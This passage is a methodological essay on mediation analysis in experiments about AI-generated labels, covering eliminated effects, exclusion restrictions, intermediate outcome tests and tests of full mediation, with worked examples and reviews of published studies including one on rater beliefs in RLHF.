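A health platform would remove the label's whole penalty if it could persuade every patient that a doctor had checked the advice. Telling every patient that nobody had checked it would also shrink the penalty, by 0.3 points, but only because ratings would fall by 0.9 points for unlabelled advice and 0.6 for labelled advice.

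### An indirect effect mixed with an interaction

It is tempting to read the eliminated effect as the part of the label's effect that runs through the belief. In fact it has two components. For a belief fixed at m, it equals

E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + {E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] − E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]}.

The expression before the plus sign is the natural indirect effect with the label present, −1.2 in the example. The expression in curly brackets is the *reference interaction*. It is the label's direct effect when raters hold the beliefs they would have without the label, −0.1, minus its direct effect when they all believe m. If m is "checked", the interaction is −0.1 − 0 = −0.1, and the sum is −1.3. If m is "not checked", the interaction is −0.1 − (−1) = +0.9, and the sum is −0.3.

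The experiment reveals only the sum. We can split it here because the example supplies the ratings that nobody gives.

The interaction can even make up the whole eliminated effect. Suppose half of the raters believe that a human checked the text, whether or not they see a label, and that believers and non-believers give the same ratings as before. The average rating is 4.5 without the label and 4 with it. If everyone learns that a human checked the text, both averages rise to 5. The eliminated effect is −0.5, the whole penalty, even though the label changed no one's belief.

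A researcher would be wrong to conclude that the label lowers ratings by weakening the belief. Telling raters about the check would still remove the penalty, and a company deciding what to print beside the label may not need to know more than that.

If the label's direct effect on each rater is the same whatever they believe, the interaction is zero and the eliminated effect equals the indirect effect. Researchers can partly test this by fixing the belief at more than one value. If the eliminated effect changes with the fixed value, for example from −1.3 to −0.3, there is an interaction. If it stays the same, that suggests there is none, though interactions in opposite directions could cancel out across raters.

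### What "AI-generated" means to readers

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tried to change what raters thought the label itself meant. In their first experiment, with almost 2,000 Americans, the label lowered ratings of news headlines whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a human or ChatGPT had written them. The second experiment, in March 2024, looked for the reason. About 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom each saw ten headlines, laid out like Facebook posts without a named source. They rated from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share each headline and how accurate it was. Chance placed them in one of five groups:

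- *Control*: no headline had a label.
- *No definition*: the AI-written headlines had a label saying that artificial intelligence had generated the text.
- *Weak definition*: the same label, with the explanation that a journalist had chosen the topic and written the article, and AI had improved its clarity and adapted it to the news outlet's style.
- *Medium definition*: the same label, with the explanation that a journalist had chosen the topic and AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources.
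- *Strong definition*: the same label, with the explanation that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article.

The main comparisons combine accuracy and sharing, and cover only the AI-written headlines. A negative number means the group named first gave lower ratings.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No definition vs control | −0.11 | −0.19 to −0.03 |
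| Strong vs control | −0.08 | −0.16 to −0.01 |
| No definition vs weak | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.07 |
| No definition vs medium | −0.11 | −0.19 to −0.03 |
| No definition vs strong | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.06 |
| Strong vs weak | −0.12 | −0.20 to −0.05 |
| Strong vs medium | −0.09 | −0.17 to −0.01 |
| Medium vs weak | −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.04 |

The label lowered ratings when readers learned that AI had done everything, and about as much when they had no definition. The weak and medium groups, who learned that a journalist had been involved, did not differ significantly from the control group (p = 0.91 and 0.32). Altay and Gilardi infer that people assume full automation unless told otherwise, and that this assumption causes the penalty.

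Earlier experiments fit this account. Altay and Gilardi note that two other teams, Longoni and colleagues and Toff and Simon, told participants that the AI worked with little or no human involvement. The penalties in those studies, between 1.9 and 3.6 percentage points, were similar to the drops in perceived accuracy that Altay and Gilardi found when they gave no definition (3.7 points in their first experiment and 2 in their second). We would expect this if readers who receive no definition assume a similar one.

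### Similar ratings, possibly different beliefs

The argument rests mainly on comparing no definition with the strong definition. The experiment found no difference between these two groups, but this estimate is imprecise. Its interval runs from −0.10 to 0.06, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference half as large as the undefined label's effect of −0.11. Among the American participants alone, only the weak-definition group differed significantly from the group without a definition.

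Even identical ratings wouldn't show that readers held the same beliefs. Readers who were given no definition may have thought of an unreliable website or a made-up story and happened to mark the headlines down by the same tenth of a point.

Altay and Gilardi therefore also asked participants to rate how much they agreed with statements about what the label usually means, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Those who had received no definition agreed most that AI wrote the whole article, with an average of 5.11. But their average for AI choosing the topic was 3.29, below the neutral midpoint of 4, so they seem to have accepted only half of the strong definition. They also agreed (4.77) with more modest meanings, such as AI writing a first draft.

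Altay and Gilardi describe the assumption as full automation "with no human supervision". But the strong definition doesn't mention supervision, and none of the seven questions about the label's meaning covered it. The experiment therefore didn't test whether readers believed that nobody had checked the text, though they may well have.

A larger problem is that the headlines had no named source, and the weak definition supplied one. It described a professional journalist who chose the topic and wrote the article for a news outlet. Readers may have trusted these headlines more because of the journalist, whatever they thought about automation.

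Suppose the label lowers every rating by 0.1 points for some reason unrelated to automation, and learning that a journalist was involved raises any headline's rating by 0.1 points. The groups given no definition or the strong one would then score 0.1 points below the control group, while the groups given the weak or medium definition would match it. This is very close to the published pattern.

Ruling this out would require a group that reads that a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, then sees the headlines without a label. In the invented case, this group would rate the headlines 0.1 points higher than the control group. The label would still lower ratings by 0.1 points among people who knew about the journalist, so the eliminated effect would be zero. Altay and Gilardi's five groups don't allow this comparison, because only groups that saw labels were given definitions.

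The article's data may allow a partial check, because participants who read a definition also rated human-written headlines without labels. If the weak definition had made people more trusting of news in general, those ratings should have risen too. The article compares ratings of unlabelled headlines only between the control and no-definition groups, which did not differ significantly. If the mention of a journalist raised trust only in the headlines it described, this check wouldn't detect it.

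This matters more because the effect in the second experiment was small. Ratings dropped by 0.11 points, about 2% of the scale's range. In the first experiment, labelling false headlines as false lowered their ratings by 0.56 points. A side effect of a tenth of a point would hardly matter there, but it could account for the whole result of the second experiment.

Altay and Gilardi's checks answer one objection, that participants ignored the definitions. Participants had to say what the label meant immediately after reading its definition, which they then saw again. When asked at the end, their answers still tended to match the definition they had read. General trust in the news was also about the same whether or not people saw labels, so the labels probably didn't work by making people distrust news as a whole.

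Neither check separates automation from the presence of a journalist. Altay and Gilardi acknowledge a related limit, that they can't tell whether it mattered more that AI chose the topic or that it wrote the article. They suspect the writing mattered more, because of how people answered the questions about meaning.

The experiment is good evidence that an explanation can change the label's effect, which is useful to social media companies. It is weaker evidence that assuming full automation causes the ordinary penalty.

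### The exclusion restriction

The journalist example violates the *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that a manipulation affects the rating only through the belief it is meant to change. A belief supplied by the experimenter must also have the same effect as one that raters form themselves. If a prominent notice about checking makes raters think harder about errors, the results won't describe raters who merely assume that someone checked.

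The six-group design can tolerate some violations. Suppose the sentence "A human checked this text" also makes the platform look responsible, which adds 0.4 points to every rating. Both averages in that row rise from 5 to 5.4, so the label's effect is still zero. The side effect cancels because it is the same with and without the label.

It wouldn't cancel if the sentence also restored raters' belief that someone had put effort into the text, since the label had damaged that belief. Ratings of labelled advice would then rise for two reasons, and the experimenter would attribute the whole rise to the belief about checking.

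### When raters only half believe the information

Raters may also doubt what the experimenter tells them, and a weak manipulation makes the belief look less important than it is. In the medical example, suppose the sentence about checking convinces only half of the raters who would otherwise doubt the check. The share of believers then rises from 90% to 95% without the label and from 30% to 65% with it, and the average ratings are 4.95 and 4.3. The label now appears to lower ratings by 0.65 points even when raters have read about the check, so the eliminated effect is −0.65 instead of −1.3.

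The problem is worse if the label itself makes people doubt the information. If the sentence convinced everyone who saw no label and nobody who saw one, the averages would be 5 without the label and 3.6 with it. The eliminated effect would be +0.1, and the experimenter might conclude that the belief about checking was irrelevant. Experimenters should therefore ask raters in every group what they believe. But dropping the doubters would be a mistake because it would undo the balance that randomization created, as it may have done in the COVID-19 debates.

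If the exclusion restriction holds and the information never pushes anyone's belief the wrong way, the experimenter can correct for partial belief with *instrumental variables*, a method that divides the effect of the information on ratings by its effect on the belief. Among raters who saw the label, the sentence raised the average rating from 3.6 to 4.3 and the share of believers by 35 percentage points. Dividing 0.7 by 0.35 gives 2 points, the true effect of the belief on ratings among the labelled raters whose minds the sentence changed.

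A side effect of the sentence would distort this result, especially if the sentence changed few people's minds. If it also added 0.2 points by making the platform look responsible, the estimate would be 0.9/0.35, or about 2.6. With the same side effect but only 10% of raters convinced, the estimate would be (0.2 + 0.2)/0.1 = 4, twice the true effect.

### Raters who guess the purpose

Participants sometimes work out what an experimenter hopes to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, 62% of participants said afterwards that AI labels would lower the perceived truth of headlines, so most could have guessed the main hypothesis. In the second, participants in the weak group read a reassuring definition, answered a question about it and then read it again. Some may have concluded that they weren't supposed to rate the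 headlines lower because of the label.

Showing each person labelled and unlabelled items side by side may make the study's purpose more obvious. Altay and Gilardi report that in Longoni and colleagues' experiment, the AI label lowered headlines' perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when participants saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 when they saw both AI and human labels. This isn't proof of a demand effect, because a direct comparison may have helped people notice a difference they cared about. An experimenter could learn more by telling a random part of the sample what the study predicts. If these participants' ratings don't move towards the prediction, a wish to please the experimenter probably isn't producing the result.

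### Information equivalence

The exclusion restriction can fail because honest, attentive raters reason well. Facts are correlated outside the experiment, so learning one gives raters evidence about others. Altay and Gilardi point out that fully automated articles may be common at low-quality news outlets and are rare at major ones. A reader who learns that AI chose the topic and wrote the article therefore has good reason to suspect a low-quality outlet, and may rate the headline lower because of that suspicion.

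Dafoe and colleagues call the missing condition *information equivalence*. If Z is the version of the text a person reads and B is their belief about some background fact, the condition is B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every person. Their review found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of survey experiments that used scenarios.

They tested the condition on a question from international relations. In 2015 they asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support using force against an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Half read that the country was a democracy and half that it was not. They then ran *placebo tests*, which look for effects on beliefs that the treatment should not change. They asked about ten background facts, including the country's region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. The questions were about the country ten years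 earlier, to keep participants from treating these facts as results of democracy.

In the basic version, the word "democracy" changed the answers to all ten questions. People pictured a richer, whiter and more Christian country that was friendlier to the United States. Dafoe and colleagues compared three remedies:

- Asking participants to treat the scenario as general did almost nothing.
- Stating facts about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those facts and closely related ones, but left large differences on the rest.
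- The most effective remedy was an *embedded natural experiment*, a story in which something close to chance decides the fact of interest. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. The president either dies, and the army takes over, or survives, and so does the democracy.

In this case the remedies made little difference to the main result. People were less willing to attack a democracy in every version.

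For medical advice, an experimenter could tell raters that the platform picks half of its answers at random for a doctor to check, and then tell them whether it picked this one. Raters would then have no reason to think that a checked answer came from a more careful author. The patient's age would make a good placebo question, since a random check can't depend on it. But if raters think a checked answer is more accurate because they believe a doctor checked it, that is part of the effect under study.

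Stating the odds is important when a story involves a lottery. In another experiment, Dafoe and colleagues told some people that they had won a childcare place in a company's lottery and others that they had lost. The two groups still held different beliefs about the company, perhaps because the losers assumed that there were very few places. The results may also apply only to the situation in the story. For example, raters might care less about a doctor's check on a platform that leaves half of its answers unchecked.

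### Designs that aim at the indirect effect

Researchers who want the indirect effect on its own sometimes run two separate experiments, one showing that the label changes the belief and another showing that the belief changes the rating. Keele, Tingley and colleagues call this the fallacy of the causal chain in *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search Intervention*. Both links can be positive on average while the indirect effect is negative, as in an earlier example.

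Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, work out what better designs can establish. Their *parallel design* splits the sample at random. In one half, the experimenter randomizes only the label and measures the belief. In the other, the experimenter randomizes both the label and the belief. This design is very close to the six-group design, but it is meant to isolate the indirect effect.

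Estimating the indirect effect this way requires the exclusion restriction and Robins's assumption that the label's direct effect on each rater is the same at every level of belief. The medical example violates Robins's assumption, because the label directly lowers ratings by a point among everyone except believers. The interaction must be zero for each rater, because the estimate can be wrong even when the average interaction is zero. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the interactions cancel out, and the method gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1.

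Without this assumption, the parallel design gives a range of possible values for the indirect effect. When belief and outcome are both yes-or-no, the range can sometimes show whether the effect is positive or negative. An experiment that randomizes only the label can never show this without further assumptions, because its range always includes zero.

In one of their examples, neuroscientists used magnetic pulses to change activity in part of the brain while people decided whether to accept unfair offers of money. Everyone wore the same apparatus and nobody knew whether it was active, which made the exclusion restriction more plausible. Beliefs are unusual mediators because an experimenter who changes one by telling raters something can't keep them unaware of what they were told.

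In a *parallel encouragement design*, the experimenter only nudges the mediator. Some raters might read a news story about a hospital that checks all its AI answers, others a story about a hospital that checks none, and the rest no story. A nudge is less likely to have side effects, but the design covers only *compliers*, people whose belief the nudge can move, and generally gives a range for their indirect effect. It also assumes that the nudge doesn't move anyone's belief in the wrong direction. Imai and colleagues worry that people who write about a frightening memory, a common way to induce anxiety, may feel calmer afterwards. Likewise, a story that emphasizes how careful a hospital is could make a suspicious rater more suspicious.

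In the *crossover design*, some raters see the label in the first round and others in the second, and the experimenter holds each rater's belief in the second round at its first-round value. This is close to the experiment that Robins and Richardson describe for observing Y(1, M(0)), except that the experimenter does not return raters to their earlier state. The design identifies the average indirect effect even if label and belief interact, as long as the first round does not influence the second.

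Imai and colleagues suggest a version for job applications. A researcher could take the real résumés of black applicants, change only the names to ones that sound white, and send the original and altered résumés to different employers. The qualifications would stay the same because they are written on the résumé, but a rater's belief about checking is harder to hold constant.

A *crossover encouragement design* replaces that control with a nudge back towards the earlier belief. For yes-or-no beliefs and outcomes, it identifies the average indirect effect among people who return to their earlier belief only because of the nudge. A long gap between the rounds would help keep the first from affecting the second. In an immigration survey that Imai and colleagues discuss, people answered about two weeks apart, and the earlier question had little influence on the later answers. But raters might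 still recognize a text after two weeks and remember its label.

### When the label costs nothing

All these designs need a label that has an effect, and some labels seem to have none. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Participants were told that an "expert AI model" or a human "policy expert" had written it, or were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval: 2.89 less to 0.80 more), and by 0.11 points more than with no label (1.73 less to 1.96 more). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the labels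 didn't significantly change judgments of the argument's accuracy or willingness to share it.

Disbelief can't explain this, since 92% of those who saw a label believed it. However, the study could have missed a small effect, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect a gap of 3 points between the AI and human labels. The interval includes the possibility that the AI label reduced the average persuasive effect by almost a third compared with the human label. When the researchers excluded people who doubted the label, the gap grew to 1.82 points (with an interval from 3.74 points less persuasion under the AI label to 0.10 points more), though the exclusions may have made the groups less comparable.

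Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled condition also differs from Altay and Gilardi's. Altay and Gilardi told everyone, including the control group, that any AI-generated headlines would carry a label, so people had reason to think unlabelled headlines were human-made. When Gallegos and colleagues gave no author, 39% of participants thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Adding the AI label therefore changed fewer people's beliefs about the author.

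The word "expert" may matter most. Both labels vouched for the author's competence, which could have removed the doubt behind the usual penalty for an AI label. The study by Gallegos and colleagues corresponds to only one row of the six-group design, the one in which everyone receives reassuring information. Without a second row whose labels say only "AI" or "human", we can't tell whether the reassurance removed a penalty or there was none to remove. Gallegos and colleagues suggest varying the source and the expertise label separately, and warn that people may give "expert" less weight when it describes a machine.

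Labels had clearer effects on pictures. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11. A photograph is often the main evidence that something happened, and viewers who see the label learn that this evidence may be worthless, whereas an argument about college athletes is no worse if a machine wrote it.

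Two further findings are consistent with this explanation. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research on health information, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, but that strong arguments partly offset this effect. Altay and Gilardi report that in Toff and Simon's study, the label reduced trust in news articles much less when readers could see which sources the AI had used. People may rely on beliefs about the author mainly when they have little other information, as when they see only a headline. An experimenter could test this by showing the same claim with and without its supporting evidence, and separately varying the label and the information about checking in each version.

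## Evidence that a treatment moved the belief

Many researchers skip both formal mediation analysis and experiments on the belief itself. Instead, they show that the treatment changed both the belief and the rating, and offer this as evidence that the belief caused the change in the rating. Measuring a treatment's effect on a supposed mediator for this purpose is called an *intermediate outcome test*.

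### A self-driving car that crashes

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that raters judge an AI system's behaviour partly by what they believe the system can do. For example, driving fast is a good choice if a self-driving car can handle it but dangerous otherwise, so raters' opinion of the car's skill should affect which kind of driving they prefer.

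Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people. One group watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, another watched a video of it crashing, and a control group watched no video. Everyone then chose between fast and cautious driving. The researchers kept only highly confident answers, and their exclusions cut the sample to 146 and then to 138, or 46 in each group.

The three groups' choices differed (p = 0.033). Raters who watched the crash chose more cautiously than those who watched the good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta between these two groups was 0.31, which is the chance that a random rater from the crash group is more cautious than a random rater from the good-driving group, minus the chance of the reverse. Neither video group differed significantly from the control group, so it isn't clear whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them less cautious,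 or both. If each video had half of the total effect, a comparison with 46 people per group would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

Dandekar and colleagues present the result as a chain with two links, the first being that the videos changed beliefs. Raters answered in their own words, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 turned the text into belief scores. An open question doesn't suggest an answer, but a rater who mentions the crash may get a low score for describing the video, whatever they think the car can do in general. The paper compares the scores of the two video groups with no significance test. It has no comparison with a group that saw no video, so we don't know how either video changed beliefs relative to that baseline.

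The second link is supposed to be the effect of belief on choice, but the study compares people who saw different videos, so it estimates the total effect of the video on choice. A vivid crash may make people uneasy about speed in any car, and they would then choose caution regardless of their opinion of this car. Their opinion of the car could fall at the same time without affecting their choice.

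Two more groups would help separate these explanations. One could watch an equally frightening crash by a human driver, which gives no evidence about the car's skill. The other could read the car's accident record as plain figures. If the vividness of the crash matters, the first group should become more cautious, and if the belief about the car's skill matters, the second should.

Keeping only confident answers creates another problem, because the video may affect how confident people are. Imagine that neither video changes anyone's choice, and half of the raters prefer caution after either one. The crash makes the cautious raters surer, so 80% of them are highly confident, compared with 40% of those who prefer speed. After the video of good driving, these percentages are reversed. Dropping the unsure answers leaves 60% of each video group, so comparing group sizes would not reveal the problem.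 But two-thirds of the remaining raters choose caution after the crash and only one-third after the good driving. Filtering alone has produced a Cliff's delta of 0.33 for this yes-or-no choice, slightly more than the study found.

The actual distortion is probably smaller, if there is any. Excluding people who were guessing does reduce noise, and a video that makes cautious people more confident has still had a kind of effect. Analyzing all the answers, with confidence as part of the outcome, would show how much the result depends on the exclusions.

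### A belief that moved when enjoyment did not

In the short-fiction experiment, the author label changed a belief greatly but had very little effect on the ratings. Todasco and Cesare had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words each. Each reader saw one story, attributed to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to no one. The analysis covered 254 people and excluded 46 who failed to recall the author or to answer a question about the story.

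| Author shown | Estimated writing time (minutes) | Average enjoyment (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 148 | 5.08 |
| None | 75 | 4.81 |
| AI | 6 | 4.88 |

The times are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses. The differences in enjoyment could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49).

Readers who guessed longer writing times enjoyed the stories more, even among those who all saw the AI label (a correlation of 0.37). This suggests that readers may care how long a story took to write, but liking a story may instead have led them to guess a longer time.

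Effort may also matter but be offset by something else, such as readers being impressed that a machine wrote the story. Todasco and Cesare ran exploratory mediation analyses for each story, comparing the AI label with each alternative. The indirect effects through writing time ranged from −0.56 to −0.99 points. They describe the direct effects as small and mixed in sign, but all four in their table are positive, and two are above one point.

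This is weaker evidence of cancellation than it looks, because the total effect is close to zero for three of the four comparisons. If generous readers make the indirect effect look too large, the regression will also produce a positive direct effect to balance it.

Another explanation is that the study was too small. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the 95% interval for the gap in enjoyment between the AI and human labels runs from about −0.65 to +0.26. The average penalty that Raj and colleagues found would be about 0.3 points here, which this experiment could easily have missed. The exclusions may also have affected the gap. In the group that saw the human label on one of the stories, 27% of readers forgot the author, compared with 12% elsewhere, and those who remained reported the highest average enjoyment of any group.

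Finally, the label may have affected some readers differently from others. Willingness to recommend an AI-labelled story rose by 1.17 points for each standard deviation of positive feeling about AI, but by only 0.39 points for a human-labelled story. Readers with a low opinion of AI preferred the human label, while enthusiasts showed no such preference, so the average over both groups describes neither very well. This result is only for recommendations and doesn't show whether effort affected some readers' enjoyment.

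I put most weight on the sample size explanation because it requires no special assumption about readers, but the other explanations are compatible with it.

### What the averages can hide

Intermediate outcome tests are common. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (Blackwell, Ma and Opacic, 2024) reviews 487 empirical papers from three leading political science journals. Of the 161 that tested a mechanism quantitatively, about 40% used an intermediate outcome test, and only 16 papers used formal mediation analysis. Many researchers prefer intermediate outcome tests because they seem to need no assumption beyond randomization.

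Blackwell and colleagues prove that randomization alone doesn't justify either of the conclusions researchers draw from testing whether a treatment moved a belief. Some researchers treat a change in the belief as a sign that the treatment worked through it. Others are more careful and use the test only to rule mechanisms out, on the grounds that a belief the treatment didn't move can't explain the treatment's effect.

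The reason is that people differ. Imagine that raters estimate, from 0 to 10, how much of a text a human wrote. Half of them assume that a machine did nearly everything, and they like machine-written text. The other half assume that a human did most of it, and they like human writing. A label saying "human + AI" then moves both groups towards the middle:

| Raters | Effect of label on belief (a) | Effect of one point of belief on rating (b) | Indirect effect (ab) |
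|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Second half | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Average | +1 | +0.5 | −2.5 |

This is the fallacy of the causal chain again. Both average links are positive, and multiplying them gives an estimate that the label raises ratings by 0.5 through the belief. The label actually lowers them by 2.5, because it disappoints everybody.

The test can't rule out a mechanism either. If the label raised the first half's belief by 1 point instead of 3, the average change in belief would be zero, but the indirect effect would still be (−1 − 2)/2 = −1.5.

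With a yes-or-no belief, Blackwell and colleagues divide people into types. *Mechanism compliers* are those whose belief the treatment moves in the expected direction, and *mechanism defiers* are those whose belief it moves the other way. Everyone else keeps the same belief and has no indirect effect. This gives two equations:

- Average change in belief = share of compliers − share of defiers
- Indirect effect = (share of compliers × effect of belief on compliers) − (share of defiers × effect of belief on defiers)

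An intermediate outcome test estimates only the treatment's average effect on the belief. Under sequential ignorability, the belief has the same average effect on compliers and defiers, so the indirect effect is the treatment's average effect on the belief multiplied by the belief's average effect on the rating. But researchers usually choose this test to avoid assuming sequential ignorability.

For yes-or-no beliefs and outcomes, Blackwell and colleagues calculate the full range of indirect effects that fit the data. If the only assumption is that treatment was randomized, this range always includes zero, however large the sample. One of their examples is an experiment by Balcells, Palanza and Voytas, in which some of about 500 students in Santiago took an hour-long tour of a museum about the victims of the Pinochet dictatorship. The tour raised the share with strong negative emotions by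 46 percentage points and the share with strong support for democratic institutions by 15. These results don't establish that emotion was part of the reason support rose, because the indirect effect through negative emotion could be anything from −22 to +80 points.

### If the belief can move only one way

The test is more useful under *monotonicity*, the assumption that the treatment never moves anyone's belief in the unexpected direction (people whose beliefs do move that way are called defiers). Under that assumption, if the average change in belief is zero, nobody's belief changed, so the belief can't explain any of the effect.

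Small changes in belief are informative too, because they limit the indirect effect. With a yes-or-no belief and outcome, the indirect effect can't be larger, in either direction, than the average change in belief. A label that changes the beliefs of 4% of raters can't alter the share of favourable ratings by more than 4 points through that belief. If it changes the beliefs of 60%, the limit is 60 points, which rules out very little. The test is therefore most informative when the belief hardly moved. A huge shift, like the one from 148 minutes to 6, is compatible with an indirect effect of almost any size.

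Monotonicity isn't enough to establish a mechanism, because the belief may have no effect on the ratings of the compliers, the people whose belief the label changed. Knowing that the belief raises ratings on average doesn't help, since that average also includes people whose belief the label didn't change. Blackwell and colleagues show that the sign of the indirect effect through the belief can be determined only under a much stronger assumption, that the treatment and the mediator each affect every person's outcome in one known direction or not at all. A researcher who can assume that already knows much of what the study was meant to find out.

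Monotonicity seems a safe assumption for the comparison between the two videos, because few people, if any, would think more highly of a car after seeing it crash than after seeing it drive well. The assumption is less clearly safe for labels. A reader who takes an unlabelled story for ten seconds of chatbot output might guess that it took longer after reading that the author is "an AI system specialized in creative writing". Some people do assume AI authorship without a label, as in the persuasion study by Gallegos and colleagues.

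Researchers can partly check the monotonicity assumption by estimating the treatment's effect on the mediator in many subgroups. Blackwell and colleagues do this with a *causal forest*, a machine-learning method that searches for groups who respond differently. They apply it to an experiment by Kalla and Broockman, in which people read and summarized a story about a transgender person or an undocumented immigrant. The treatment increased the share who were concerned about the group's suffering by 4 points and reduced prejudice by 3. But the estimated effect on concern was negative in some subgroups, so monotonicity looks doubtful. Even if monotonicity held, the indirect effect could be anything from about −5 to +4 points, which includes both zero and the whole effect.

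In the museum experiment, no subgroup's negative emotions fell, which is reassuring, but people within a subgroup could still have moved in opposite directions. If the researcher allows for defiers making up at most 5% of the sample, the limits on the indirect effect widen by up to 10 points on each side, so even a belief that didn't move on average could account for a 10-point effect.

Blackwell and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't defend these assumptions should look for other predictions on which the rival explanations disagree. For the self-driving car, raters could also choose between two equally easy routes, one of which passes the scene of an old accident. The crash video should not affect this choice if raters care about the car's skill, but it might if it has made them think about accidents.

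### Testing whether the belief is the whole explanation

These data provide little evidence about whether a belief matters, but they can sometimes show that it isn't the only thing that does. In *Testing Mechanisms*, Kwon and Roth (2026) test the *sharp null of full mediation*, the hypothesis that the treatment affects each person's outcome only by changing the mediator. In the notation used earlier, this means that Y(1, m) = Y(0, m) for every person and every belief m.

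The test requires a randomly assigned treatment and, in its simplest form, monotonicity. It doesn't require the belief to be as good as randomly assigned, so a confounder like liking for AI can't invalidate it. The hypothesis resembles the exclusion restriction on instrumental variables, with the treatment as the instrument, and Kwon and Roth adapt tests that economists use to check instruments.

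The idea is to look at people whose belief would be the same either way. If the treatment works only through the belief, it can't affect them. Here is an invented version of the driving study with 100 raters in each group:

| Opinion of the car and choice | After good driving | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the car, chooses fast | 50 | 20 |
| Trusts the car, chooses cautious | 10 | 25 |
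| Doubts the car, chooses fast | 10 | 10 |
| Doubts the car, chooses cautious | 30 | 45 |

After the crash, 45 raters still trust the car. By monotonicity, they would also have trusted it after the good driving. If the video works only through trust, they would have made the same choices too, so the 25 who choose caution should be among the trusting, cautious raters in the good-driving column. But that column has only 10 such raters, so at least 15 of the 45, or a third, must have become cautious without losing trust in the car.

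Full mediation and monotonicity together imply two inequalities. For any choice, the share of people who both trust the car and make that choice can't be larger after the crash than after the good driving, and the share who both doubt the car and make that choice can't be smaller. A study has to allow for chance, since random variation can break either inequality in a small sample.

This test addresses the doubt about vividness, because if the crash frightens people regardless of what they think of the car, some raters who still trust it should become cautious. Dandekar and colleagues collected both beliefs and choices, which the test requires, but 46 people per group is probably too few. In simulations based on an experiment with 284 people, the test Kwon and Roth recommend detected a real violation 63% of the time.

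That experiment, by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, took place in Saudi Arabia, where most men underestimate how many other men accept women working outside the home. Some of the men learned the true figure. They were then more likely to sign their wives up for a job-search service, and three to five months later their wives were more likely to have applied for jobs. If the information had worked only through the service, it could not have increased the number of women who applied for jobs without being signed up. But the informed group had more of these women, and Kwon and Roth reject full mediation (p = 0.02). They estimate that the information affected job applications in at least 11% of the couples who would not have used the service either way. This minimum stays above zero unless more than 7% of the sample were defiers, men who would sign their wives up only if they had not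 learned the figure.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. In another experiment, therapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan made them more financially independent seven years later. Kwon and Roth reject the hypothesis that the whole effect came from having a grandmother in the home (p = 0.02), or from a better relationship with the husband (p = 0.03). They can't reject the hypothesis that the two together explain the whole effect (p = 0.65), but this means only that the data are compatible with it. The test can miss direct effects if they are small or if too few people keep the same value of the mediator. If the treatment moves the mediator so much that everyone's value could have changed, the test can't detect any direct effect.

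It would therefore be of little use for the short stories. The label changed the estimated time greatly, and the estimates take many values. A researcher could group them into "under an hour" and "over an hour", but would have to assume that the difference between five minutes and fifty minutes doesn't affect enjoyment.

Errors in measuring the belief can also make the test reject full mediation when it is true. Suppose 60 of 100 raters trust the car after seeing it drive well, but only 20 of 100 do after seeing it crash. Everyone who trusts it chooses fast and everyone who doubts it chooses cautious, so the belief explains the whole effect of the crash on their choices. If GPT-4 misreads one answer in five, it will wrongly record 8 of the 40 doubters as trusting after the good driving, and 16 of the 80 after the crash. The number of cautious raters who seem to trust the car doubles, which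 looks like a direct effect in the test. Kwon and Roth give a correction for cases where the error rates are known. A researcher could estimate GPT-4's error rates by having people code a sample of the answers without knowing which video each rater saw, provided that the human coding is accurate.

Huber and colleagues offer a test that doesn't need monotonicity and also works for beliefs on a continuous scale. They compare people who have the same belief and the same measured traits, and check whether the treatment still predicts the outcome. If it does, either the treatment also affects the outcome in ways other than through the belief, or something confounds the belief and the outcome. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. In the Pakistani experiment, it rejects even the combination of grandmother and husband (p = 0.013). Confounding alone could cause this rejection, so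 it doesn't contradict Kwon and Roth's result.

The test assumes that separate influences don't cancel out exactly. In the earlier example of a belief that has no effect, liking for AI exactly cancelled the label's direct effect, so the data would pass this test at any sample size even though both conditions it checks are false. Exact cancellation must be rare, but near-cancellation would be almost as hard to detect. The test also needs many more people than most rating studies have. In simulations where a fifth of the total effect bypassed the mediator, the test detected the bypass 21% of the time with 1,000 people and 84% with 4,000.

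## Models of choice that contain the rater's belief

A *structural model* uses an equation to derive a rater's choice from the rater's values and beliefs, a step that the methods so far do not specify. If the equation is right, a researcher who knows the choices and either the values or the beliefs can work out the other. This matters for RLHF because developers want a reward model to learn what raters value without also learning their mistakes.

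### From values to choices

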